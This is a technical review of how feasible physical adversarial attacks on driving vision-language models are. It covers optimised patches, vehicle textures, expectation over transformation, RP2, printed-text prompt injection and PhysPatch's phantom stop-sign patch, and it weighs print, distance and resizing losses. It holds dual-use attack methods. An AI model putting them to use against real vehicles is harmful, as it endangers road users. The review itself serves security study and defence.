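# Physical adversarial attacks on vision-language models in real traffic: how feasible they are

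## How does a driving VLM work, and what makes an attack on it physical?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Since about 2023, researchers have adapted VLMs to driving. A driving VLM receives images from a car's cameras and an instruction, such as "turn left at the next junction", and returns a driving decision, an explanation of the scene or a path for the car to follow. Papers also call these systems LVLMs (large vision-language models), MLLMs (multimodal large language models) or, when they output actions, VLAs (vision-language-action models).

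An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that makes its output wrong. In many experiments on driving VLMs, the experimenter makes that change in an image file and can control every pixel. A physical attacker places an object on or beside the road and has much less control, because the object can affect the model only through the images the car's own camera captures.

Conventional automated cars divide the work among separate components: perception finds objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a trajectory. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, found that this modular design dominates in industry because engineers can debug it and hard-code safety rules into it. Its weaknesses prompted the move towards language models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*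 (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how hand-built interfaces break down in rare situations and how perception errors carry through to later components. A VLM brings broad knowledge from its earlier training and can give reasons for its decisions in words. It also responds to words in the picture, which exposes it to a kind of attack that plain object detectors never faced.

### From camera frame to steering command

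Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the whole process as one nested function:

$$y = f_p\big(f_l(f_v(\text{image}),\ f_t(\text{text}))\big)$$

The vision encoder $f_v$ turns the camera image into image tokens, which are lists of numbers that each summarise part of the scene. The tokenizer $f_t$ does the same for the written instruction. The language model $f_l$ takes both sets of tokens and produces output tokens. Post-processing, $f_p$, turns these into a sentence or a series of waypoints (future positions for the car) that software then converts into brake, throttle and steering signals. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula without $f_p$, since its attack targets the text output itself.

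*LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows how one driving VLM, a research model built for a simulator, processes a single frame. Four cameras and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) supply the input. An image network extracts features from each camera view, and a second network combines them with the laser data into a top-down map of the surroundings. This produces about 406 tokens per frame, most of them for cells of the map, a few for likely waypoints and one for the traffic light. Because one instruction can take hundreds of frames to carry out, that many tokens per frame would overload the language model, so a compression module reduces each frame to four tokens. The language model receives these four, the tokens of earlier frames and the instruction, and a small network converts its output into waypoints. Two PID controllers, feedback loops that keep correcting the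 gap between a desired and an actual value, then follow the waypoints. One sets the steering from the heading, and the other sets throttle and brake from the speed.

An attack through the camera has to overcome all of this. A pattern on a poster can affect the model's output only if some trace of it remains after the 406 tokens are reduced to four, and the model also holds tokens from frames taken before the poster came into view. The laser scanner (LiDAR) still measures the shape of the road, whatever the poster shows. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) excludes models with LiDAR for roughly this reason, because the extra sensor changes what there is to attack.

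The last stage, which produces the output, varies most between systems. Hu and colleagues sort it into four types. A language head emits words or coded action tokens. A regression head computes numbers directly, such as a steering angle or waypoints. A selection head scores a set of candidate trajectories and picks one, and a generative head starts from random noise and refines it into a path. An attack has to flip only one command if the output is a word, but if the output is a list of coordinates, it has to move them far enough to affect the driving. Some designs also split the job between a slow VLM that gives guidance and a fast conventional planner that drives. The planner can enforce physical and safety limits, so an error in the VLM's guidance doesn't necessarily cause a driving error.

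Recent systems mix these types. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) builds on InternVL3-1B, a small general-purpose VLM. A light network attached to the language model computes 20 points along the path ahead for the steering controller, and separate action tokens set the target speed.

### The models that researchers attack

Three research models from December 2023 recur in the attack literature. Dolphins (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) is a conversational driving assistant that takes video, text and past control signals and answers in text. DriveLM (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) works through a chain of questions about an image, covering perception, prediction and planning in turn, then states a behaviour and produces a trajectory. LMDrive is the only one of the three designed to steer a simulated car continuously.

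In DriveLM, the model answers a chain of questions, using its earlier answers as context for later ones. The behaviour stage condenses these answers into one of five speed categories and one of five steering categories, and the motion stage turns those categories into a path. A false statement about a pedestrian at the perception stage can therefore affect the final path.

Other teams use general-purpose VLMs in place of driving models. The two that matter most here are GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and offers only through an interface, and InternVL2.5, an open-weight family from December 2024. The "DriveLM" results that Burbano and colleagues report come from GPT-4o or the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 answering DriveLM's questions, not from the model that Sima and colleagues trained. All of these models are two or three years old. *SafeDriveVLA* shows that the general architecture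 is still current, but a success rate measured on GPT-4o does not establish how well an attack would work on another model.

### Terms for attacks and tests

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles the original but shifts the model's prediction to the attacker's choice. In the image-file version the attacker adds a small disturbance $\delta$ to the picture, subject to a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel:

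$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value can change by up to a tenth of the full range. This limit keeps the change faint, but it lets the attacker alter every pixel in the frame, including the sky and road surface, which no object on a street can do.

Physical attacks usually limit where the image changes rather than how much. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern, optimised to make a model err, that may look like anything but must stay inside one region. When the same team moved from image files to print, they dropped the perturbation budget and started with patches covering 12% of the image. A printed-text attack, also called a typographic attack or visual prompt injection, places readable words in the scene instead. Both attacks need a carrier, which is the sign, billboard or vehicle that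 displays the pattern or words.

A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular output, for instance "proceed" where the right answer is "stop", while an untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. The difference affects how significant a success is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose attack is untargeted, count two very different harms as success: lower scores for the model's answers on a benchmark and dangerous behavior by the simulated car.

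In NIST's scheme, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to send the model inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Researchers use "black-box" loosely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use it for an attacker who cannot query the victim model in the car. Burbano and colleagues use it for one who can query the model beforehand and knows the instructions its operator gave it, which a strict reader might call grey-box.

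The last distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In open-loop testing, the model responds to fixed images, and its output doesn't affect what it receives next. In closed-loop testing, the output moves the vehicle, and the next image is taken from the new position. Shao and colleagues built their benchmark around this difference because open-loop scores miss errors that accumulate. In a closed loop, a small deviation caused by an attack may grow, or the car may drive past the patch and recover.

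Even a test in a moving simulation can produce the kind of result expected from an open-loop test. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials that meet the attacker's criterion, and both the trial and the criterion vary between studies. Fernandez and colleagues describe their experiments as closed-loop, but their ASR is the share of video frames in which the model recommends the unsafe action, and it does not count collisions. Burbano and colleagues count images, and tests with vehicles tend to count whole runs, so a 75% rate per frame is not equivalent to a 75% rate per run.

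### Five levels of realism

Experiments differ most in how close they come to traffic. From furthest to nearest, the levels are these:

1. Pixels altered in the data stream. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran LMDrive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and added noise to its camera images every 50 frames. Nothing in the simulated street changed.
2. A simulated object. Fernandez and colleagues placed a patch of one square metre on the advertising panel of a bus shelter in CARLA, and a simulated car approached it at 30 km/h.
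3. A printed object, photographed. For *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed paper bars on a real speed-limit sign, photographed it from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 m, and ran sign classifiers on the pictures.
4. A moving test vehicle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patches to a stop sign and to an obstacle vehicle on a track they had built, and let two small robot vehicles drive the course on commands from Dolphins.
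5. A production car. Here a customer's car, running its maker's own software, would pass a printed object beside a road. None of the VLM experiments described so far did this.

Papers use the phrase "real-world" for tests at several of these levels. The sign photographs are labelled "real-world experiments", although no vehicle was involved. Burbano and colleagues report a "real world deployment" in which they printed signs and photographed them with a robot car's own camera; the success rate is based on the model's answers to those photographs. The tests with robots on the built track are also called "real-world", as is an experiment in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024). In that experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used Dolphins to control a test vehicle on a proper automotive platform, but they added the noise directly to the camera input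 instead of placing an object in the scene.

The phrase isn't exactly misused, since the sign, the camera or the vehicle was physical in each case, but readers can't tell from it which one was. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is awkward to classify because it has the most car-like vehicle and the least physical attack. It belongs with the data-stream tests, because how the attack reaches the model matters more than the vehicle when the question is whether an object on a street can do this. The experiment shows that a wrong output can move a real vehicle off its path, but leaves open whether a printed object could produce that output.

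### What a physical attack must achieve

Shen and colleagues describe two gaps between a fault in an AI component and a fault in a car. The first is between what an attacker can do in the world, such as adding a sticker, and the pixel changes the model responds to. The second is between a wrong output from the model and a wrong movement by the car. The attacker also doesn't know the model inside the car, so a physical attack has to overcome three problems during the same approach.

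A physical attack must still work after a camera captures it. The bus-shelter patch of Fernandez and colleagues was 512 pixels wide as a digital file. When the car was ten metres from the crosswalk, where the driving decision has to be made, the patch filled 5–7% of the width of the camera image. Their version of Dolphins takes images 336 pixels wide, so if the software scales the whole frame down to that size, the patch is only about 17 to 24 pixels wide.

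The pattern must also fool a model that the attacker probably cannot inspect. Attackers usually optimise the pattern on a surrogate, a model they do have, and rely on transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on a model it was not optimised for.

The attack must also change the manoeuvre in time. At 30 km/h, a car covers the 20 metres between first sight of the bus-shelter patch and the decision point in about 2.4 seconds, assuming the shelter stands at the crosswalk. Errors at other moments may not affect what the car does. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied stop-sign attacks on conventional object detectors and put the braking distance at 30 mph at around 15 metres. In its simulated car, a tracking component kept tracking a sign once the detector had found it, so the car still braked when an attack hid the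 sign at other distances but failed just before the braking point.

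## What is lost between the image file and the car's camera?

A perturbation budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale lets an attacker change each pixel by up to about 25 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Zhang and colleagues chose this budget after testing values from 0.01 to 0.4 on three driving VLMs, because larger budgets improved the attack only slightly. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million pixels, and the attacker can adjust each one in whichever direction misleads the model most.

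An attack on the image file can slightly change every pixel in the frame, but a physical attacker controls only one object in it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) adds that a pattern can't rely on the background behind a sign, because it changes as the camera moves, and that a camera may not register a very faint change. A stop sign 30 m away fills about 0.08% of the frame. Even if the attacker changes those pixels by the full range, ten times the per-pixel limit of the image-file attack, the total change is under 1% of what the image-file attack can make. Total change is a crude measure, since a neural network responds to the direction of a change as well as its size, but it helps explain why physical attacks use bold, visible patterns.

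### The losses in order

The first losses come from the printer, which can't reproduce every colour a file can hold and shifts many of those it can. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found significant colour errors even in the best commercial 3D printing of the time. To allow for these errors, they designed their patterns to withstand a shift of up to 0.15 in each colour channel, which is more than the whole 0.1 budget, and a scaling of each channel by 0.7 to 1.3.

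Restricting an attack to printable colours doesn't always weaken it, though. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure which ones their printer could reproduce. They then used only those colours to optimise decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air. In simulation, the restriction raised the attack's success on three of six models that label each pixel of an image. It lowered success on two of four object detectors and on a model that takes its target class from a text prompt. That last model is the closest of the group to a VLM, but a single model is weak evidence of how VLMs would respond. When the team printed and photographed the decals, they detected no effect, but the test was so small that it could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, and the simulation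 had predicted 12.1%.

Paper prints also lack the reflective sheeting of real road signs. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attached paper stop signs to a real one and drove towards them. Their detector picked up the real sign from farther away than the paper signs, including the unaltered ones. They attributed this to the paper signs being smaller, blurrier and less reflective. On a glossy print, glare can cover part of the pattern from some positions. Dirt on the sign or the lens hides more of it.

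Sunlight changes brightness far more than a faint attack does. Athalye and colleagues let the light on their objects vary from half to double. Halving the pixel values reduces a contrast of 25 levels to about 13, and the edge of a tree's shadow across a sign can easily have more contrast than that.

Viewing angle depends on how the surface faces the road. Suppose a sign faces oncoming traffic and stands 4 m to the side of the camera's path. The camera sees it about 8 degrees off head-on at 30 m and 22 degrees off at 10 m, so it loses little of its apparent width. If an advertising panel stands in the same place but parallel to the road, the camera sees it 82 degrees off head-on at 30 m, and it keeps only 13% of its apparent width. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, covered a simulated car with an adversarial texture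 and showed it to the driving VLM Dolphins. Attacks often failed at a viewing angle of 22.5 degrees, so the team used three times as many training views from that angle as from either of the other two.

Distance shrinks the object. A camera with $W$ pixels across and a horizontal view of $\theta$ records an object of width $s$ at distance $d$ with a width in pixels of

$$w = \frac{W}{2\tan(\theta/2)}\cdot\frac{s}{d}$$

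For a 1,920-pixel camera with a 60-degree view and a sign 0.75 m wide at 30 m, this gives 1,663 × 0.025, or about 42 pixels. Shrestha and colleagues express the same loss from the side of the design. If a pattern has $R$ texels (the smallest elements of the printed design) across a side of $s$ metres, and each image pixel covers $g$ metres of the surface, then the number of texels that fall within one pixel, measured along one direction, is

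$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

A design 256 texels wide on the sign at 30 m gives a $\rho$ of about 6. Each pixel then averages a block of roughly 6 by 6 texels, so fine texture turns into flat colour. Kong and colleagues saw the effect even at short range, where their texture worked better at 5 m than at 10 m.

Motion blur degrades the image less than one might expect, at least on a smooth road. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 14 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure. This smears a sign 4 m to the side by about one pixel at 30 m and about nine at 10 m, where the sign is 125 pixels wide. Vibration adds to the blur. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of patches that mislead robot-control models, names motion blur, noise, clutter and perspective distortion as reasons why its attacks did worse in physical scenes than in simulation.

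The camera also sets its exposure for the whole scene, so a low sun behind the sign can leave the pattern almost black. Its image processor then corrects the colour balance, sharpens edges and suppresses noise. Noise suppression removes faint, fine-grained variation, which makes up most of an image-file attack. Athalye and colleagues modelled sensor noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, as large as the perturbation budget.

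Some systems compress the video before the model receives it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) cites earlier work in which JPEG compression, rescaling and reduced colour depth each removed adversarial patterns quite effectively. The paper's own patterns, which were much bolder, survived such processing.

### Shrinking the frame for the encoder

The last step, resizing, often discards the most detail. If the software scales the full 1,920-pixel width down to the 336 pixels that Dolphins takes, the sign at 30 m shrinks from 42 pixels to about 7. The encoder then cuts the image into squares 14 pixels wide (also called patches, but unrelated to adversarial patches) and turns each into one token. The sign fills only about a quarter of a square's area, so a single token may have to represent the sign, any pattern on it and the trees behind it.

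| Distance to a 0.75 m sign | Width in the camera image | Share of the frame | Width after scaling to 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 pixels | 0.03% | 4 pixels |
| 30 m | 42 pixels | 0.08% | 7 pixels |
| 20 m | 62 pixels | 0.19% | 11 pixels |
| 10 m | 125 pixels | 0.75% | 22 pixels |

Other software scales the image's height to 336 pixels and crops the sides. The sign then spans 13 pixels at 30 m, but if it stands 4 m to the side, it leaves the cropped image when the car is still about 12 m away.

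When a sign appears small in the image, it is harder for the model to read as well as for the attacker to hide. Hiding a sign achieves nothing if the model can't yet read it, so the attack's success depends on whether the pattern becomes effective before or after the sign becomes legible.

Resizing also doesn't rule out an attack with coarse structure. When the bus-shelter patch of Fernandez and colleagues is scaled down in the same way, each pixel at the encoder's input averages several hundred texels, which removes much of the patch's detail. The team optimised the patch by placing it in the scene and querying Dolphins, so the search could select only for structure that survived the resizing.

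Higher-resolution encoders preserve much of the detail that lower-resolution ones lose. The InternVL models, for example, cut an image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and encode each one separately. With four tiles across, the image is 1,792 pixels wide and the sign at 30 m spans 39 pixels, almost three encoder squares. A small pattern then covers far more pixels, but the real sign is also much clearer to the model, and experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger. Tiling also complicates the attack, because a roadside object can cross from one tile to the next as the car approaches, and the pattern has to work on both sides of the boundary.

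### Optimising for the losses in advance

An attacker who knows about these losses can build them into the search for a pattern. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Ordinary attacks look for a pattern that works on one image. EOT looks for one that works on average over many randomly altered views:

$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

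Here $x$ is the original object or image and $x'$ the altered one. Each $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change in lighting or a full 3D rendering, drawn from a distribution $T$ that the attacker chooses. The first term rewards a high probability of the attacker's target answer after the transformation. The second penalises visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. At each step the algorithm draws new transformations, computes how the average over them responds to small changes in the pattern, and adjusts the pattern accordingly.

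Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside $T$. A wider $T$ generally requires a more visible pattern. Their physical objects had to withstand any rotation, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. When a car approaches a sign from 30 m to 10 m, the sign's apparent size triples. Fernandez and colleagues also used a narrow range of random changes: shifts of up to 5 pixels, brightness between 0.9 and 1.1 times the original, and a small contrast change, with no blur or tilt.

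The average also doesn't show which views the pattern fails in. A pattern that works in 80% of views may fail in the few frames in which the car has to brake, and the formula counts those frames the same as any others unless the attacker gives them more weight.

Printability needs a term of its own. Eykholt and colleagues took over a non-printability score from earlier work on face recognition:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p\,\in R(\delta)}\ \prod_{p'\in P} |\hat p - p'|$$

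$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern, and $P$ is a set of colours the printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together its distances from all the colours in $P$. The product is zero if the colour matches one of them exactly. A colour far from all of them adds a large penalty, which pushes the search towards printable colours.

Their whole method, called Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, combines this score with a version of EOT:

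$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V} J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask $M_x$ is 1 where the attacker may place a sticker and 0 everywhere else, so the pattern $\delta$ stays on the sign. $J$ measures how far the classifier $f_\theta$ is from giving the target answer $y^*$. The images $x_i$ include both synthetic variations and real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles, because Eykholt and colleagues thought that synthetic changes alone would miss subtle physical effects. $T_i$ moves and tilts the pattern to match each photograph.

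The printability score checks colours against a list, usually a generic one. Shrestha and colleagues criticise this because the score then doesn't represent any particular printer. The score also leaves out how a permitted colour shifts on paper, how glossy the paper is and how the camera changes the result. Fernandez and colleagues only clipped colour values to the range 0 to 255 and lightly smoothed the pattern. Clipping guarantees a valid image file, but many valid colours are outside a printer's range.

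*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks robot-control models that reason in words before acting. It replaces the fixed list with a small neural network that learns how colours change between the file and the camera, and it also computes how the table under the patch maps onto the camera image. The attacker may use calibration data from the place of the attack for both. That is plausible for a robot bolted to a bench, but someone who puts up a poster for a passing car doesn't know the car's camera or the light on the day.

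### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

In 2017, it was still unclear whether any adversarial pattern could fool a classifier when filmed by a moving camera. The year before, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Many still fooled a classifier, but all the photographs were taken close up and nearly head-on. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry* that distance and angle would defeat such attacks in traffic. A car's camera records a sign many times as the car approaches, so a majority vote over the frames should correct the occasional error.

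Their main test used a budget of 51 brightness levels, twice what Zhang and colleagues later chose. They made adversarial versions of 100 cropped stop signs with three methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. For each method they computed a destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that stopped working after printing and photographing. Against the YOLO object detector, the rate rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m for an iterative attack, and from 51% to 93% for another method. In a drive test with a camera behind the windscreen, the detector rarely misread the printed signs. In one case, it mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames.

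These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. None of the three methods optimised for more than one view, so the test covers only patterns that weren't prepared for the camera. The detector was also weak at baseline, recognising only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m. For a coarser pattern, made to fool a sign classifier, the destruction rate even fell with distance, from 70% at 0.5 m to 22% at 1.5 m. However, an A4 page at 1.5 m looks about as large as a full-size sign at 5 m, so the losses at realistic driving distances could be far greater than those Lu and colleagues measured.

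Athalye and colleagues tested their EOT patterns from different viewpoints. Across 1,000 images, the patterns produced the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random simulated views. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from many positions. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. A pattern can therefore stay effective as the viewpoint changes, at least when the object is small and close to the camera and the attacker knows the classifier's internals.

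Eykholt and colleagues used RP2 to design black and white stickers for a real stop sign. With the stickers on, a classifier misclassified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all the lab photographs, taken at 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet, or 1.5 to 12 m) and angle. They also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and sampled every tenth frame, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames.

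In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. A detector has to find the sign in the scene, while a classifier only labels a picture that already shows one. The RP2 team had cropped each sign by hand before classifying it. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping and resizing the sign to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which was the point in dispute. Eykholt and colleagues later tried looser, partly random crops. The share of images given the attack's target label fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on another, although total errors stayed at 90% or more.

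By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had themselves fooled detectors. They optimised a stop-sign pattern over frames from 12 videos and printed three versions. All three worked reliably when the team pasted them into video. As physical signs, two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which had a much more extreme pattern, was more effective, but the team thought poor contrast with a tree behind the sign might have helped.

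In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues extended their RP2 method to cover changes in a sign's position, size and perspective within the scene. A poster that covered the whole sign hid it from YOLO in 85.6% of video frames in a lab and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers hid it in 85% and 63.5%, respectively. The team had not optimised the poster for Faster R-CNN, and it hid the sign from that model in 85.9% of frames in the lab but only 40.2% outdoors. In this experiment, changing both the model and the setting reduced the success rate far more than changing either alone.

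Lu and colleagues were right about patterns made for a single view, but their first title is wrong as a general rule. The attacks that worked did so at short range, and they needed large, visible changes and full knowledge of at least one model. The 2018 attack fooled detectors from up to 30 feet (about 9 m) away, less than the roughly 15 m a car needs to brake from 30 mph.

### Print-and-camera tests on VLMs

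Most recent tests of printed attacks on models that combine vision and language use robot arms, whose cameras are close to the pattern and often fixed. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18 cm printed patch, mounted to face an overhead camera, cut a robot's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. These conditions strongly favour the attack. If the camera is a metre away, the patch fills as much of its view as a poster more than 5 m wide would fill at 30 m.

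Making a robot do one particular wrong thing is harder. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a printed patch that made a robot pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an earlier method. Both patches hung at the same place on a wall, and the optimisation allowed for colour shifts and perspective. With so few trials, the gap between the methods could be chance. The success rate of about half is still informative, because the unattacked robot picked up the watch in 93% of trials when told to.

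These experiments measure how well an attack works after printing. To isolate what is lost between the file and the car's camera, a team would have to test the same pattern on the same driving VLM as an image file, as a print in front of a fixed camera and as a print filmed from a moving car. None of them does this. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), published in November, is among the new work that tests patches mainly as image files, and it acknowledges that sensor noise, lighting and camera angle may weaken them.

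Printed words seem to lose less than optimised patterns, presumably because letters are coarse, high-contrast shapes that VLMs have learned to read under poor conditions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested printed text by day, at dusk and at night, with different amounts of blur, at angles from 0 to 60 degrees and at distances from 1 to 5 m. Success rates exceeded 80% across the models tested. The text had to be larger at longer distances, as the pixel formula predicts. Letters that are just large enough at 5 m would have to be six times as tall at 30 m.

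## How are patches and vehicle textures made to deceive a driving VLM?

An attacker can write a word on a sign by hand but needs a computer search to find an optimised pattern, because nobody can tell by looking which arrangement of colours will mislead a network. Most searches for patches and vehicle textures follow the same steps.

The attacker chooses where the pattern may go. In an image file, a mask $M$ marks the place, as in the RP2 attack on stop signs, and the altered image is

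$$I_{\text{adv}} = I\odot(1-M) + \delta\odot M$$

Here $I$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the pattern and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a vehicle texture, software that draws a 3D model from any viewpoint replaces the mask. The program then puts the pattern into many scenes, usually with the random changes used in expectation over transformation, and runs each scene through a model. It computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants. Finally, it computes how small changes in the pattern affect the loss, adjusts the pattern to reduce the loss, and repeats the process.

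This last step requires access to the internals of either the target model or a surrogate. Without that access, the attacker can only try variants and compare the model's answers, as Fernandez and colleagues did with Dolphins.

The attacks differ most in what the loss measures. The loss can measure the model's answer, such as the probability that it writes "proceed", or the features the vision encoder computes before the language model writes anything.

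### Why attackers aim at the encoder

A driving VLM uses the same image tokens to describe a pedestrian, choose a manoeuvre and explain the choice, so if those tokens are wrong, every answer starts from wrong information. A pattern optimised against one answer may not affect the others. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang et al., 2025) tested this with digital noise on general-purpose VLMs and found that noise optimised to spoil image captions did little harm to question answering. It then optimised noise to turn the encoder's image tokens away from their original direction, without using any questions or answers. With the noise limited to 2 or 4 brightness levels out of 255, this cut captioning performance by 94.5% and question answering by 75.7%.

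They also give a mathematical reason why the damage carries through. An alignment layer converts the encoder's tokens into the form the language model takes. If that layer is linear, with weights $W_a$, then

$$\|\Delta z_m\|_F \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(W_a)\,\|\Delta z_v\|_F$$

$\Delta z_v$ is the change in the encoder's tokens, $\Delta z_m$ is the change in what the language model receives, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the layer can scale a change. If that factor is above zero, the inequality guarantees that an attack that changes the encoder's tokens also changes the language model's input, but the model's output may stay the same.

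Encoders of this type also produce a class token, which summarizes the whole image, and many earlier attacks targeted it. Mei and colleagues calculate that, for a disturbance of the same size, attacking the class token shifts the image tokens at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ as far as attacking them directly, where $n$ is the number of image tokens. With 256 image tokens, that is less than a fifth as far.

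Patches built for object detectors don't exploit any of this. A detector returns boxes, labels and confidence scores, so a patch can succeed by pushing one score below a threshold. Kong and colleagues argue that such attacks are less effective against a VLM because it composes a free-form answer of many tokens. Published comparisons mostly support this, though some of the older patterns do work on VLMs. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) adapted two patch methods from detector research, which succeeded in only 0.1% to 8.8% of images across twelve VLMs. However, the team limited both methods to faint changes of at most 16 brightness levels within 1% of the image, while patches for detectors can normally use any colour. Kong and colleagues set no such limit on the textures they tested. One patch and three vehicle textures from earlier work, mostly on detectors, made Dolphins give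 wrong planning answers in 14% to 36% of their trials.

### PhysPatch: a patch for a surface in the scene

Guo and colleagues designed PhysPatch to choose the patch's location, shape and content together. A segmentation tool first divides a road image into numbered regions. GPT-4o then uses the image and the numbered map to pick the region best suited to an advertisement. An extended version of the paper, *PhysPatch* (2025), includes the instruction given to GPT-4o, under which the surface should be flat, prominent and unobstructed, and may be a building or the side of a parked vehicle.

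The program then assigns pixels values that peak at the centre of that region and fall off smoothly. The pixels with values above a threshold form the mask. During the search, the program raises the values wherever extra area would help the attack, but the threshold also rises steadily, so the mask shrinks. It stops shrinking at an area of 120 by 120 pixels, 1% of a 1,600 by 900 frame.

"Physically plausible" therefore means that a language model classified the surface as suitable for a poster, based on a single image. The procedure doesn't check whether the surface stays in view as the car moves. Filling 1% of the frame also takes a large surface. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a square surface has to be about 0.9 m wide at 10 m, or 2.6 m wide at 30 m.

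The attack is targeted. Its aim in the main tests is a stop sign that isn't there, since an unexpected stop can cause a collision. GPT-4o's drawing tool supplied a picture of the target, and the search moves the features of the altered road image towards the features of that picture. It does so on three surrogates, all versions of CLIP, an openly available image encoder. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \big(1-\cos(g_i^{\text{adv}}, g_i^{\text{tar}})\big) + \eta \sum_i \big(1-\cos(f_i^{\text{adv}}, f_i^{\text{tar}})\big)$$

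where $i$ runs over the surrogates and the cosine measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction. The $g$ terms are class tokens. The $f$ terms are condensed image tokens: a singular value decomposition finds the dominant patterns among the tokens, and the program keeps the ten strongest. Guo and colleagues reason that encoders differ in the details and share the main patterns, so a match on the main patterns should transfer better. In each round the program also crops the image at random, always keeping the centre of the patch. A crop that missed the patch would give no information about how to improve it.

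These refinements add little individually. On GPT-4o, the full PhysPatch method succeeded on 40.3% of images. Its success rate was 37.9% with a fixed square instead of the adaptive shape, 38.8% without the decomposition, and 37.5% with ordinary random crops. Two earlier attacks that also match the features of a target picture under random cropping reached 29.4% and 34.3%, while the other six methods stayed below 6%. Most of PhysPatch's gain over those six therefore comes from feature matching under random cropping, which it took from earlier attacks.

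#### Models and success rates

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on twelve general-purpose models, using questions about 992 images from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They left out Dolphins and DriveLM because they considered those models overfitted to narrow scenarios. When asked which object was most likely to influence the car's next decision, the models gave answers matching the phantom stop sign in 10.9% (Qwen2.5-VL-max) to 40.3% (GPT-4o) of images. LLaVA-v1.6-13B and Llama-3.2-90B were close to the top of that range. Models that reason at length before answering also gave matching answers, OpenAI's o3 in 17.7% of images and QVQ-Plus in 29.2%.

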